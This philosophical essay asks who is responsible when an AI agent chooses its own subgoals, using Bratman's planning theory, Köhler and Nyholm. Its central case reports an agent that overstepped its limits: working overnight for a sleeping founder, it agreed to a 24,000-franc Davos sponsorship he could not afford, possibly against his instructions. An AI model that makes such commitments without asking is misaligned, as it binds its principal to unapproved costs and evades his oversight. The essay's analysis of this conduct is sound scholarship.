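# Who Is Responsible for the Subgoals an AI System Chooses

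## Goals, subgoals and what it means to author a decision

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as web search, email and text messages, and often with no person approving each step. Whoever gives it the goal, the goal-setter, leaves some or all of the means open. The agent therefore chooses subgoals, intermediate aims that it adopts because they serve the goal, and acts on them. People usually ask whose decisions these were only when a step does harm or commits the goal-setter to something they never asked for, and their answers conflict. Some hold that the decision belongs to the goal-setter, and some that it belongs to the agent. Others divide responsibility among several parties or deny that anyone is responsible.

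A case from January 2026 shows the problem in a fairly harmless form. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Cade Metz reported the case for the New York Times in March, and The Star's *AI agents* (2026) carries the full text. While Heyneman slept, the agent searched the internet for people connected to the event, texted them, and tried to negotiate a speaking spot or at least coffee with people he wanted to meet. In a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When Heyneman told the organisers he could not afford it, they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

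The Times did not print his instructions, though their wording matters a good deal. Metz writes that the agent went "against his original instructions", which suggests that it broke a limit he had set. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a tort law paper that uses the case as an example, writes that it had "gone beyond his instructions", which suggests that it did something they didn't cover. Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, a product called Tasklet, gave another possible explanation in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* He said that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. Lee has an interest in that explanation, but it may be right. None of these accounts mentions a budget.

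### From a goal to a string of steps

At its launch Tasklet (2025) promised customers that they would have no flowchart to build. They describe a process, and the agent works out how to carry it out. The mechanism behind this is simple in outline. OpenAI, explaining its coding agent Codex, calls it "the agent loop" and puts it at the heart of every AI agent. For the Davos request it would have run roughly as follows (the Times reported the search, the messages and the negotiation; the subgoals in between are a reconstruction):

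1. The program puts Heyneman's message into a prompt, the text that the model receives, together with any standing instructions.
2. The model generates a response. This contains a subgoal, such as finding people who have a say over speakers, and a tool call, which is a request that the program run a web search.
3. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text.
4. The model generates again, now from the longer text. There are names in it, so the next subgoal is to contact them, and the next tool call sends a message.
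5. Replies come in and join the text. The model revises its subgoals in their light: most contacts lead nowhere, one businessman is willing to talk, so the aim becomes a deal with him.
6. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message in place of another tool call. Control then returns to the user.

A single turn of this kind can include many rounds of generation and tool use. OpenAI notes that the closing message may be a follow-up question to the user, so the agent could have stopped and asked. But nothing in the loop requires it to ask, and accepting a sponsorship would have needed only the tools used to ask for coffee, since both are messages. A person who lets a program send messages has also let it agree to things. Lee advises letting an agent draft any number of emails but not letting it send any without a check.

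Yao puts the same sequence on a timeline. The user issues an instruction at *t₀*, the agent breaks it into subgoals at *t₁*, and from *t₂* to *tₙ* it runs tools, evaluates the results and may revise the subgoals. The path can depart from what the user meant or what the developer expected at any of these points. According to the reported facts, Heyneman contributed only at *t₀* that night.

### Bratman's planning theory

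People also settle on ends first and work out the means later. The planning theory of intention, which the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s, describes how they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. A standard approach began with the last two and tried to explain intention in terms of desires and beliefs. On this approach, someone raises an arm intentionally because they want a cab and believe that raising an arm will get one. Bratman (1987) took intentions for the future seriously in their own right and treated them as elements of partial plans.

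Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons for forming such intentions rather than making each decision only when it is time to act. Deliberation takes time and effort, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also have to coordinate with others and with their own later activities, which is hard if they decide nothing about next Sunday until that day. An intention therefore involves a commitment that a mere desire lacks. It normally controls what the person does when the time comes, and until then it shapes what else the person considers and decides.

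In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This plan is partial because it settles the end but leaves open how he will get from the hotel to the airport. He has to fill it in by adding the missing means and preliminary steps. One option is the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. That existing plan rules out the limousine before he starts weighing options, which is what Bratman means by a filter of admissibility. A cab or a bus after the meeting would fit his plans, so he compares those two, weighing speed and convenience against cost.

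The example contains most of the norms that the theory places on a planner. His plans must be consistent with one another and with his beliefs. They must also be means-end coherent, which means he has to fill them in with subplans at least as extensive as he believes they now require. Someone who intends to fly on Sunday but never gets round to the question of the airport violates this norm, even if none of his plans conflict. Coherence therefore requires the planner to think further about how to carry out his plans, and consistency rules out some of the options.

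The remaining norm is stability. A plan that someone reconsiders every hour is useless for coordination, so the default is to leave it alone. If Bratman comes to believe that he cannot do what he intends, he is rationally obliged to reconsider. Less decisive news may prompt him to reconsider but doesn't oblige him to. For example, he has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and when he arrives, the tickets are more expensive than he expected, though he has enough money with him. Perhaps he would choose differently if he started afresh. But rethinking has drawbacks too, and it can be reasonable to buy the ticket without rethinking, even when rethinking would have changed his mind.

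*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. One component proposes means to the agent's existing ends, and another proposes options when circumstances change. A "compatibility filter" checks each option against the plans the agent has already adopted, and the options that pass go on to deliberation. A separate override can let through an option that fails the check if it is important enough to put the old plan in question. The admissibility filter was therefore an explicit part of an AI design 38 years before the Davos case. The loop in the last section has no such part, so any filtering a language-model agent does has to come from the model's response to its input text, unless a developer adds an external check.

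### The Davos request as a partial plan

Heyneman had a partial plan in this sense, because he had settled the end and left the means open. Unlike in the trip to the airport, something other than the planner filled in the means.

Judged by means-end coherence alone, the agent did well. It found the steps that the goal required and carried them out overnight. But it failed on consistency, and an example from Bratman and his co-authors shows why Heyneman could not have spotted the conflict by looking at the goal. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can consistently plan to buy a book afterwards, because she might use a credit card. Her plans conflict only if she plans to buy the book *with cash*. Similarly, nothing in Heyneman's finances ruled out speaking at Davos, and the conflict arose only when the agent chose the means.

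If Heyneman had been filling in the plan himself, the sponsorship would have failed the filter as soon as the businessman named the price. If he had a budget, the sponsorship would have conflicted with it, just as the limousine conflicted with the old friend. Even without a budget, it would have conflicted with his belief that he did not have the money, since nobody can rationally intend to pay a sum they believe they cannot pay. Only if he had been richer could he, like the theatregoer, have considered whether the sponsorship was still worth the price.

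But a filter can only work on the plans and beliefs available to it, and the relevant ones here were Heyneman's plans and his knowledge of his bank balance. Unless the prompt or a stored memory supplied these, the sponsorship was an admissible option given the information the system had, and an attractive one because it achieved the goal. Memory was a known weakness of agents at the time. A month after the incident, Fortune (2026) quoted the complaint that memory in many agents is "either nonexistent or fragile", while users need a system that keeps track of their priorities and constraints.

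If Metz's "against" is accurate, the text contained a limit and the system let the sponsorship through anyway. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" when it lets through options that are incompatible with the agent's plans. In that version the goal-setter did his part and the system fell short, whereas in the other version the goal-setter left something out.

Stating a budget would have dealt with this step in Heyneman's case, but not with the general problem. Millgram, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's 2018 essays, stresses that reasoning from ends to means is defeasible, meaning that one more fact can defeat a good inference. Sitting in a pizza joint is a fine way to kill an hour unless the pizza is bad, the health inspection was worrying or the music is unbearable, and there is always another such condition. No goal-setter can write them all down. This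 matters less with a human assistant, who would know or guess that the head of a tiny startup does not have $31,000 to spare, or would at least ask before agreeing. People routinely fill in plans for one another. Millgram's example is a battalion commander acting on orders, whose superiors properly expect consistent planning.

This also complicates the claim that the system had no filter. Language models have a great deal of general knowledge, very likely including that founders of small startups are short of money. Even without Heyneman's particular figures, the agent may have known enough to have reason to ask. We cannot tell from the published facts how much its silence was due to missing information and how much to bad planning with the information it had.

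The filter matters for more than its usefulness. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, argues that the norms of planning track conditions of self-governance. A person who fills in a plan in light of their other plans is thereby governing their own life. A step that was never checked against those other plans is connected to the person only through the end it serves, and the competing views disagree about whether that connection is enough.

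### What "responsible" can mean

Much of the argument about such cases goes wrong because people use "responsibility" for several different relations. The weakest is causal responsibility, which even rain can have. Heyneman's message, the agent's output, the design choices of the company behind Tasklet and the businessman's offer all helped to cause the sponsorship.

Attributability requires more, because an act is attributable to someone only when it expresses their own ends or judgement, so that others can learn something from it about what that person values or thinks. Millgram finds a version of this idea in Bratman's work, where a conclusion counts as what someone really thinks because they drew it in accordance with policies they had adopted. By this test, the wish to speak at Davos was plainly Heyneman's. The sponsorship looks much less like his, although letting agents act on their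 own can also be a policy that a person adopts.

Someone is answerable for an act or outcome if others can properly ask them to justify it, even if they did not choose it. The head of an office answers for a clerk's mistake, though they may only be able to say how it happened and what will change. The Davos organisers evidently treated Heyneman as answerable, since he was the one they threatened to bar. Blameworthiness goes further than answerability, because a blameworthy person deserves reproach or resentment, while someone asked for an explanation may not.

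Legal liability follows its own rules. A court can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without finding that anyone there behaved badly, and plenty of blameworthy conduct is lawful. A law can also close off an excuse without settling who decided what. California's AB 316, as Yao describes it, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. (The legal analysis of the Davos case turns on the scope of the goal, a later topic.)

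Philosophers commonly hold that a person is blameworthy for something only if they meet two conditions. The control condition is that they had the right kind of control over it. The knowledge condition is that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and the likely results. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance can excuse what a person does.

Heyneman met neither condition when the agent said yes, because he was asleep. That doesn't settle whether he is to blame, since people are often blamed for an earlier choice. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the standard example of a drunk driver who injures someone unintentionally but can still properly be blamed. The usual explanation is that the driver had control and knew the risk when deciding to drink or drive. For Heyneman, the corresponding moment is when he sent the message and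 went to bed. He could probably have told the agent to check with him before agreeing to anything, or waited until morning to send the message.

The knowledge condition is harder to apply. Nobody could have predicted this sponsorship from this businessman, but it was easy to predict that something would go wrong sooner or later. Some users cheerfully say so. "Mistakes are going to happen," the software engineer Kyle Wild, who lets an agent pay parking tickets and text friends, told the Times. Fortune quotes the example of a system that gets 95 per cent of individual steps right over a workflow of twenty steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run with no mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, and agents have improved since, but they show how a goal-setter can expect some step to go wrong without knowing which. It is unclear whether that satisfies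 the condition, and lawyers face the same problem with foreseeability. Yao reports the argument that it is enough to foresee failures of a general kind, and grants that this may establish a duty of care. In Yao's view, however, it does not show how to divide the fault between a user and a developer who both foresaw the same general kind of failure.

The system had the offer in its text and produced the message that accepted it. It would be the leading candidate for blame if control and information were enough, but those conditions apply only to parties that others can sensibly blame in the first place. A dog on the dinner table controls its movements and can see the roast, yet few people think it deserves moral reproach.

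### Two senses of "author"

Calling someone the author of a decision can mean that their practical reasoning settled it, or that others may credit or blame them for it. Usually one person is the author in both senses. When Bratman chooses the cab over the bus, for example, his reasoning settles the choice and others may hold him responsible for it.

One person can make a choice and another be responsible for it. A speechwriter chooses a phrase, but the minister who reads it out has to answer for it. A child orders a toy on a parent's tablet and the parent gets the bill. In the Davos case, the selection of the sponsorship took place in the system, though it is disputed whether that process counts as practical reasoning. Yao's formula for this kind of delegation is that the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". This answers fairly well who made a choice, but it leaves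 open who is responsible for it, because people are sometimes responsible for a "how" that they left to others.

People who disagree about "whose decision it was" may also have different decisions in mind. Seeking a place at Davos was Heyneman's decision in both senses. As far as anyone can tell, the system chose to pursue this particular businessman, and nobody would have cared about that choice if the conversation had led to nothing more than coffee. Accepting the sponsorship was a further decision. There was also the earlier decision to let the agent agree to terms without asking. Heyneman may have made it, or the product's designers, or no one, if it was a default that nobody thought about.

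We can test our intuitions about blame by asking who would get the credit if things had gone well. If the businessman had offered the slot for free, Heyneman would presumably have said that he had landed a talk at Davos, and few would have corrected him. Anyone who would give him credit for that, but holds the machine entirely responsible for the 24,000-franc bill, needs to explain why the price changes who is responsible.

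Five views compete over cases like this one:

- The goal-setter is the author, because a person who adopts an end and knowingly hands over the choice of means has already made the steps towards it their own.
- The person and the system act together, so that the subgoal belongs to a joint activity in which their plans mesh, and neither of them decided it alone.
- The system is the author, since it selected the step from the alternatives, while the goal-setter never considered it.
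- No one is responsible: the people involved lacked the control or knowledge that blame requires, the system cannot bear responsibility at all, and the harm falls into what philosophers call a responsibility gap.
- Many people are responsible, among them users, developers and the firms that deploy these systems, even if the blame tends to land on whoever stood nearest.

Some of these views are compatible. The view that the system is the author mainly concerns whose reasoning chose the step, while the view that the goal-setter is the author mainly concerns who can be held responsible for it, so a person could consistently hold both about the sponsorship. The claim that no one is responsible is harder to combine with the others, because it denies that there is anyone to hold responsible.

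## The view that the person who set the goal remains the author

People often describe a result as their own doing when others did the work. Someone who hires a contractor can say "I'm redoing the kitchen," and nobody takes it for a lie. The view that the goal-setter is the author extends this habit to AI systems. Heyneman wanted to speak at Davos and had a program work on it, so on this view the sponsorship was one of the steps he took to get there.

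Two arguments support different parts of the view. The completion argument draws on Bratman's theory of plans and is meant to show that the step was Heyneman's own decision. The instrument argument compares AI systems to working animals. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) uses it to support the more modest claim that the people who make and use these systems can be responsible for the harm the systems do.

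### The completion argument

Bratman's theory describes planners who fill in their own plans. The completion argument applies it to a plan that something else fills in:

1. The goal-setter had a partial plan, which settled an end and left a gap where the means should have been.
2. The goal-setter dealt with the gap by assigning the system to find the means and carry them out. Making this assignment was the goal-setter's own step.
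3. The system adopted the subgoal only for the sake of the goal-setter's end.
4. When an agent adopts a subgoal in order to fill a gap in a plan, the subgoal belongs to that plan.
5. People are the authors of whatever belongs to their plans.
6. The goal-setter is therefore the author of the subgoal.

There are good reasons for this view. Bratman (1999), in *Responsibility and Planning*, remarks that you won't understand why he is typing a sentence unless you see it as part of a larger planned activity. Similarly, the agent's messages to the businessman make sense only in light of Heyneman's plan, since the agent had no use of its own for a place at Davos. A human assistant might have wanted a free trip to Switzerland, and one who agreed to the sponsorship with that in mind would have been acting partly on a private plan.

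Work on shared agency may offer further support. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, argues that people who act together must be able to act directly on one another's intentions, much as they act on their own intentions. If a system could act on Heyneman's intention in this way, it would be carrying out that intention in a fairly literal sense. But Roth's claim concerns agents who act together, so anyone who relies on it has to show that Heyneman and the program acted together.

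### Intended means, delegated means and foreseen steps

The argument goes wrong at the word "belongs". The sponsorship belonged to Heyneman's plan in the sense that it served the plan's end. To make it his decision, it would have to belong in a stronger sense: he would have to have intended it. A goal-setter can stand in at least three relations to a step that a system takes:

- An *intended means* is a step that the goal-setter has settled on. If Heyneman had written "buy a sponsorship if you have to", the purchase would have been an intended means, though a conditional one.
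- A *delegated means* is a step that the goal-setter left the system to find. The goal-setter intends the system to find something suitable and may have no idea what it will be.
- A *foreseen step* is one that the goal-setter expects, or thinks likely, without having chosen it. A user who knows that an agent tends to promise too much foresees that it may do so again.

A step can be both delegated and foreseen, as when the user lets the system choose the means and has a reasonable idea of what it will choose.

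Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, uses an example to separate intending an end from intending a means. Suppose I intend to be at a party tonight and don't care how I get there. I will probably have to do something to get there, but my intention doesn't commit me to anything in particular, and it would be fine if someone took me while I slept. Ferrero writes this intention as "S intends that *g*", where *g* is the goal. If I also plan to drive, the intention gains a "recipe" *r*, a list of some of the steps I expect to take, and becomes "S intends that: (by way of *r*) *g*". The brackets show that the recipe is only a means, so I still achieve my goal if a friend gives me a lift. But if I want to show off my new car and wouldn't go otherwise, driving is part of the goal itself.

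As far as anyone knows, Heyneman's intention had no recipe that mentioned a sponsorship. The agent supplied one later, and writing a recipe for someone's goal does not make it part of their intention. Heyneman intended that some step would get him to Davos, but it doesn't follow that he intended any particular step. Similarly, someone who orders the chef's menu intends to eat what the chef picks, but she doesn't thereby intend to eat oysters, and she will send them back if she is allergic to them.

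Means-end coherence cannot make any one step the step Heyneman intended, because dozens of different steps would satisfy it. The norm required him to settle on some means in good time, and perhaps he met it by handing over the search. But a free speaking slot or an invitation from another contact would have met it just as well.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, describes plans as settling practical issues, posing the problem of how to carry them out, filtering the solutions and guiding action. The sponsorship did none of this in Heyneman's thinking that night. He didn't wonder where to find 24,000 francs or drop other spending to make room for it. If the sponsorship guided anything, it guided the agent's side of the negotiation.

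Perhaps the person who set the goal foresaw the subgoal without intending it. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces a passage in which Bratman distinguishes sharply between what people intend and what they merely expect. Terror Bomber plans to weaken the enemy by bombing a school and killing the children in it. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will destroy the school next door. Both know the children will die, but on the commonsense view only Terror Bomber intends their deaths, while Strategic Bomber expects them as a side effect. Bratman leaves open how much this difference matters morally, but Strategic Bomber plainly bears serious responsibility either way.

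A common test of whether someone intended an effect is whether the action would have failed without it. According to the legal-philosophical chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a woman who knows that her action may well kill someone does not intend death if the action "will not have failed if no one dies". Heyneman's plan would not have failed if the agent had got him a slot for free. Some writers use "intention" more broadly, and the chapter notes that Bentham spoke of "oblique" intention. This broader usage includes at least the side effects that a person regards as morally certain. It would not cover the sponsorship, which was far from certain. At most it would cover the fact that the agent was bound to make a mistake eventually, which does not make any particular mistake certain.

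The best reply for the completion argument is that an intention can be general. Suppose a goal-setter tells the system to do whatever it thinks best and means it. Every step the system then takes fits the description "what the system thinks best", and the goal-setter did intend that. This seems right, but it gives the argument less than it needs. Under that description the goal-setter intended to go along with the system's choice. Under the description "promising 24,000 francs that I don't have", the goal-setter intended nothing, and it is the second description that the organisers complained about. Few people mean such an instruction without limit anyway. "Find a way to get me in" normally carries the thought "a way I could live with", and a step that conflicts with the person's other plans fails that condition, even if it serves the end perfectly.

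Ferrero's account also explains why Heyneman could have taken credit for a free talk even though he didn't choose the 24,000-franc bill. Ferrero allows that people can achieve what they intend by relying on other agents, and Heyneman intended the talk. Nobody would have credited him with the clever idea of approaching that particular businessman. The same goes for the sponsorship, whatever the price, because it was a means he had left open.

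The completion argument faces a further difficulty. Ferrero treats a person's own pursuit of a goal as one continuous course of guidance, which can include long stretches of watching in case something needs correcting. But when a person intends that another agent do something, the other agent's action is a separate course of guidance and not a stage of the person's own. If the Davos program was no more of an agent than a car, then what it did that night was a stage of Heyneman's pursuit, even though he wasn't watching. The more it chose for itself, the more its work looks like a separate course. So the completion argument is most convincing for systems that choose very little, which are not the systems people argue about.

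### Answering for the delegation

The view is still right that assigning the system was the goal-setter's own step. Heyneman intended to delegate, so he is the author of that decision in both senses, at least to the extent that he, rather than the product's designers, chose its terms. The organisers could therefore properly ask him why an agent working for him accepted an offer he could not honour. "I never chose that" would be a poor answer, because they are asking why he let the agent choose. He would do better to say that he had told it not to spend anything.

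Whether Heyneman also deserves blame depends on whether he took an unreasonable risk. The relevant factors are how likely an unwanted commitment was, how bad it could be for the other side, and how easily he could have prevented it. He could have told the system to ask before agreeing to anything, which would have delayed him by perhaps a few hours. But the harm to the organisers was modest, and he bore most of the loss himself. I would call this mild carelessness at most, and less than that if he had set a limit and the system had ignored it.

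Heyneman may still be responsible for the result even though the system's choice came between it and Heyneman's message. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that an intervening choice doesn't remove responsibility, even when a free adult makes it. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells a gunman, Omar, that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, which is true, and he knows there is a 0.8 probability that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar freely decides to take revenge and kills Mouzone. Under a doctrine of Anglo-American criminal law, Omar's free act breaks the moral connection between what Stringer did and the death. Blomberg thinks the doctrine is mistaken about morality. In his view, Stringer is fully to blame for the killing, just as he would be if he had fired a gun himself with the same chance of success, and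 Omar is fully to blame as well.

Others set a stricter condition. Blomberg cites David Atenasio, who holds that people are responsible for another's act only if they authorised the other to act on their behalf, and Eric Wiland, who requires a form of joint agency in which the other takes direction. Heyneman comes closer to meeting these conditions than Stringer because he asked the agent to act for him. So on either approach, the system's choice does not automatically relieve him of responsibility, although on Atenasio's it matters whether his authorisation covered sponsorships.

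However, Stringer intended and foresaw the killing. Blomberg uses "fully" blameworthy to mean blameworthy without excuse and in proportion to the badness that the person intended and foresaw. In Blomberg's view, someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrongdoing is plausibly to blame for it too, but less than fully. A goal-setter who neither chose nor foresaw a harmful step is therefore less than fully blameworthy for it, if at all.

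Bratman's *Responsibility and Planning* (1997), the original version of the essay with the typing example, supports the same conclusion. It starts from Peter Strawson's idea that to be a responsible agent is to be a fitting target of the attitudes found in ordinary relationships, such as resentment and gratitude. Bratman argues that an action's place in a plan can affect how culpable the agent is, because it can reveal the quality of the agent's will. If Heyneman had planned to get onto the programme by having a machine promise money he didn't have, the organisers could resent him as a cheat. His actual plan contained no such promise, but it may reveal that he gave too little thought to the people his AI agent would be dealing with.

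The essay also claims that a general incapacity for planning can to some extent exempt a person from normal judgements of responsibility. This doesn't excuse Heyneman, because handing over one piece of planning doesn't remove the ability to plan. The claim also doesn't imply that the agent is responsible because it plans well, since an inability to plan might exempt someone even if the ability isn't enough to make anyone responsible.

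### When the system counts as part of the person

The completion argument failed because the choice of means took place outside Heyneman. One variant of the view denies that it did. According to the hypothesis of extended cognition, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, a notebook or a phone can literally be part of a person's memory or thinking. If an AI system can be part of its user's mind in this way, then the user made the choice.

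*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) examines what this would mean for responsibility. It discusses "AI-extenders", devices that perform substantial cognitive tasks as part of the user's own thinking. For example, a taxi driver who always navigates by an app, and could barely find her way without it, forms one system with the app. Following earlier work, Telakivi and colleagues write A[E] for a person extended in this way and A+E for a group of two. Because the extender isn't autonomous, the extended agent's actions are not a collaboration.

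They then ask when an extender changes whether someone is a moral agent. On their account, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate in light of moral reasons, and act on that deliberation. Their cases are thought experiments, though existing technology could support many of the devices. In one, Riku cannot read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A smart helmet detects emotions in faces and voices, and once he has learned to use this information, he is responsible for his behaviour in situations where he wasn't before.

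Reko's case goes the other way, and it is closer to the AI agents people now use. He gets an app that schedules his tasks, drafts his replies and sometimes advises him to drop a commitment. This goes well at first, but eventually his choices come from the device rather than from him, and Telakivi and colleagues conclude that it has undermined his status as a moral agent. In another case, a memory aid feeds a man named Jari vivid images of things that never happened, until he can no longer deliberate properly. They suggest it would be unfair to demand of such people what they can no longer do, though this also depends on whether those people chose to adopt the device and knew the risks.

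So making the system part of the person does not reliably make the person more responsible, and can even make them less so. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use extension to hold the user responsible for every step. Telakivi and colleagues notice an asymmetry in their own intuitions. They readily count the device as part of the moral agent in cases like Riku's, but in cases like Reko's it seems more natural to them to say that the technology is suppressing a moral agent. If that is right, we decide whether the device belongs to the person partly by looking at how it affects the person's agency, so we can't then use its belonging to the person as an independent reason to hold them responsible.

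The Davos program was probably not an extender. The definition contrasts extenders with autonomous systems, such as a delivery robot, and a program that negotiates while its user is asleep looks much more like the robot. The variant fits a tool that suggests the next sentence while someone writes, but it barely applies to an agent left running overnight.

### The system as an instrument

Köhler's argument doesn't require the system to be part of the user, or the harmful step to be part of the user's plan. It starts from the relation of using something as an instrument, which already helps to settle who is responsible when a tool does damage. In outline:

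1. People who make or use instruments are subject to norms of care, control and information. If they break these norms and harm results, they are responsible for it.
2. This remains true when the instrument is a minimal agent, something that pursues goals on the basis of representations but cannot be morally responsible. Police dogs and horses are examples.
3. Current AI systems are also minimal agents, and like trained animals they act under the supervision of someone who can stop them or take over.
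4. There is no difference between the two that matters for assigning responsibility.
5. The makers and users of AI systems are therefore responsible for harm on the same kind of terms.

The idea that AI systems act under this kind of supervision comes from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. Köhler calls it "supervised agency" and accepts it, but rejects Nyholm's further claim that such systems collaborate with their users. Like most writers on the subject, Köhler assumes that AI systems cannot be morally responsible and does not try to prove it.

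The norms are familiar from the training and use of animals. People who breed and train a police dog must train it well enough for its job, make sure the handler can control it, and tell the handler about the risks. Handlers must keep it from harming bystanders, know what it has been trained for, and not treat it in ways that make it more dangerous. Köhler applies these duties to AI almost one for one. Developers must train and test the system, build in safety measures, and give users reasonable control. Users must know the risks of what they are doing and not modify the system in ways that increase them.

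In the Davos case, the obvious question is about control. An owner who lets a guard dog roam the town overnight can't use being asleep as an excuse if it bites someone. Heyneman supervised his agent only in the sense that he could have stopped it if he had been awake. But the norms also apply to the company behind the product. If the product let the agent accept offers without asking by default, and the company gave users no clear warning, much of the fault may lie with the company. Köhler's account does not single out the goal-setter, and using it to divide the blame would require facts about the product that nobody has published.

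Köhler adds that the norms for AI should be even stricter than those for animals, because designers and users have much more control over AI systems and users can assess the risks better. This was perhaps fair in 2020 for the self-driving cars he had in mind, but it is doubtful for someone who types a request into a commercial agent. A police handler may work with one dog for years and get to know its temper, while the user of an online agent may have had it for a week. But a user may be able to stop an agent from sending any message without approval, which is more precise control than any handler has over a dog.

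If the argument succeeds, it supports the goal-setter's authorship of the step only in the sense of who may be credited or charged, and only when someone has broken a norm or taken too great a risk. It does not show that the goal-setter decided on the step, just as a handler whose dog bites a passer-by did not decide that it should bite.

### An instrument that reasons about means

The obvious objection is that an AI agent is much less predictable than a dog. A dog can do only a few things, and its handler knows roughly what can go wrong, such as the dog biting the wrong person or running into the road. A language-model agent can find methods that its user never thought of, and one of these may cause the harm. It is hard to see how users can take proper care against a step they could not have imagined.

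One of Köhler's two replies is that minimal agency makes no moral difference if the risk is the same. Suppose I can achieve something by using either a dog or an indeterministic machine, and either way there is a five per cent chance that an innocent bystander gets hurt. My choice between them doesn't seem to affect my responsibility. The same should go for an AI system. We could compare Heyneman's agent with a faulty mailing program that sends out a signed acceptance in one run out of twenty. Anyone who ran the program knowing about the fault would be responsible for the result, and it is not clear why they would be less responsible if the acceptance came from a system that reasoned its way to it. Köhler admits to having no space for a full argument and relies on the example of the dog and the machine. I find it persuasive about blame for risk.

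The other reply addresses unpredictability. Sometimes nobody can predict what a system will do. Human players can't predict a chess engine's moves, but this doesn't matter because a surprising move hurts no one. Someone who sends an armed robot into combat without being able to predict how it will carry out its task, however, is reckless, and their ignorance is part of what they did wrong. In other cases the system is reliable but its makers can't rule out harm, as with a well-trained attack dog. Users who know this often bear the responsibility if something goes wrong, depending on how likely and how bad the harm was. If the risk was low, the harm minor and everyone took due care, Köhler says it was an accident for which no one is responsible, and he sees nothing puzzling about that.

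Köhler's picture already included reasoning about means. One of his examples of a minimal agent is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which represents the state of the board and the moves that would lead to a win. Systems can now do more with their reasoning. AlphaGo Zero could only place stones, but an agent with email and a web browser can do harm in so many ways that its user can't put a figure on the risk. The comparison that fixes the risk at five per cent leaves this out. Köhler could answer that using something whose risks you can't estimate is itself a risk, and that you should limit what it can do until you know more. That seems right for an agent that can spend money or make promises, but it would be excessive for one that only searches the web.

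The comparison of risks leaves out that an agent, unlike a dog, can accept a stranger's offer. The businessman in Switzerland was dealing with an agent that wrote on Heyneman's behalf, and he couldn't tell which messages Heyneman had read. People who let a system speak for them invite others to rely on what it says, so in that respect they are, if anything, more responsible than a dog's handler.

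## The view that the person and the system act together

On the view that the person and the system act together, the Davos sponsorship was a decision with no single author. Heyneman supplied the aim, and the agent chose the sponsorship as a step in an activity they shared. Similarly, a couple can make dinner together even if one chooses the wine and the other the spices. This view would avoid the problem that defeated the completion argument, because nobody would have to show that Heyneman himself intended the sponsorship.

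Anyone who holds this view has to show that the person acts with the system rather than just using it, and that acting together affects who is responsible. Sven Nyholm, from whom Köhler took the idea of supervised agency, tried to show both.

### From raking leaves to driverless cars

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) discusses self-driving cars and military robots. Some ethicists worry that these machines act on their own, so that no human is responsible for what they do. Nyholm accepts that the machines are agents but denies that they act independently.

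He first grades agents by what they can do. A simple robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has basic agency, because it pursues a goal on the basis of representations. An agent with principled agency also follows rules about how it may pursue its goal, as a footballer does. If a referee or another authority is watching and can step in, the agent has supervised agency. Responsible agency also requires the ability to understand criticism of one's conduct and to defend or change it. An agent may reach any of these grades in only one domain, such as traffic.

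A self-driving car gets as far as supervised agency. It uses its sensors and an internal model to reach a destination, it follows the traffic rules, and a driver or a team of engineers can take over, stop it or update it. But it can't discuss the reasons for what it did. (This was an easier line to draw in 2017. An agent built on a language model will discuss its reasons fluently, and people disagree about whether it understands the criticism.)

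Nyholm next considers who starts the activity. A small child playing with its toys while its parents watch is acting individually, because the game was the child's idea. If a parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to make sure it does the job properly, Nyholm calls this collaborative agency, even if the child does most of the work. A car never picks its own destination, so its driving is always more like raking leaves than playing.

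He connects collaboration to responsibility by imagining an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. They are acting together, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult started and managed the robbery and is the only fully responsible agent of the two. A driver who supervises a Tesla on autopilot is in the adult's position. A company's engineers are in that position when the company monitors its cars and keeps updating them until they drive as it wants. Google and Tesla responded along these lines to two crashes in 2016. Google admitted "some responsibility" when its test car hit a bus. After a fatal crash, Tesla described the customer as "always in control and responsible", though it had an interest in saying so.

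The case that most resembles today's AI agents is a mixture of the two. Someone buys a car, and the maker goes on monitoring and updating it. The traveller then sets the end and the company determines the means, so the car collaborates with both. Nyholm doesn't try to settle which of them is more responsible, but he proposes some questions for finding out:

- Under whose supervision and control is the car operating?
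- Who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is in the better position to observe how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands how it works, at least in broad outline?

He adds that ownership and people's roles also matter, because not every responsibility depends on direct control.

For the Davos agent, the answers point to different parties. Heyneman had the power to stop it but was asleep. The aim was his, but the way the agent negotiated came from the model and the product. The company presumably understood the system better than he did.

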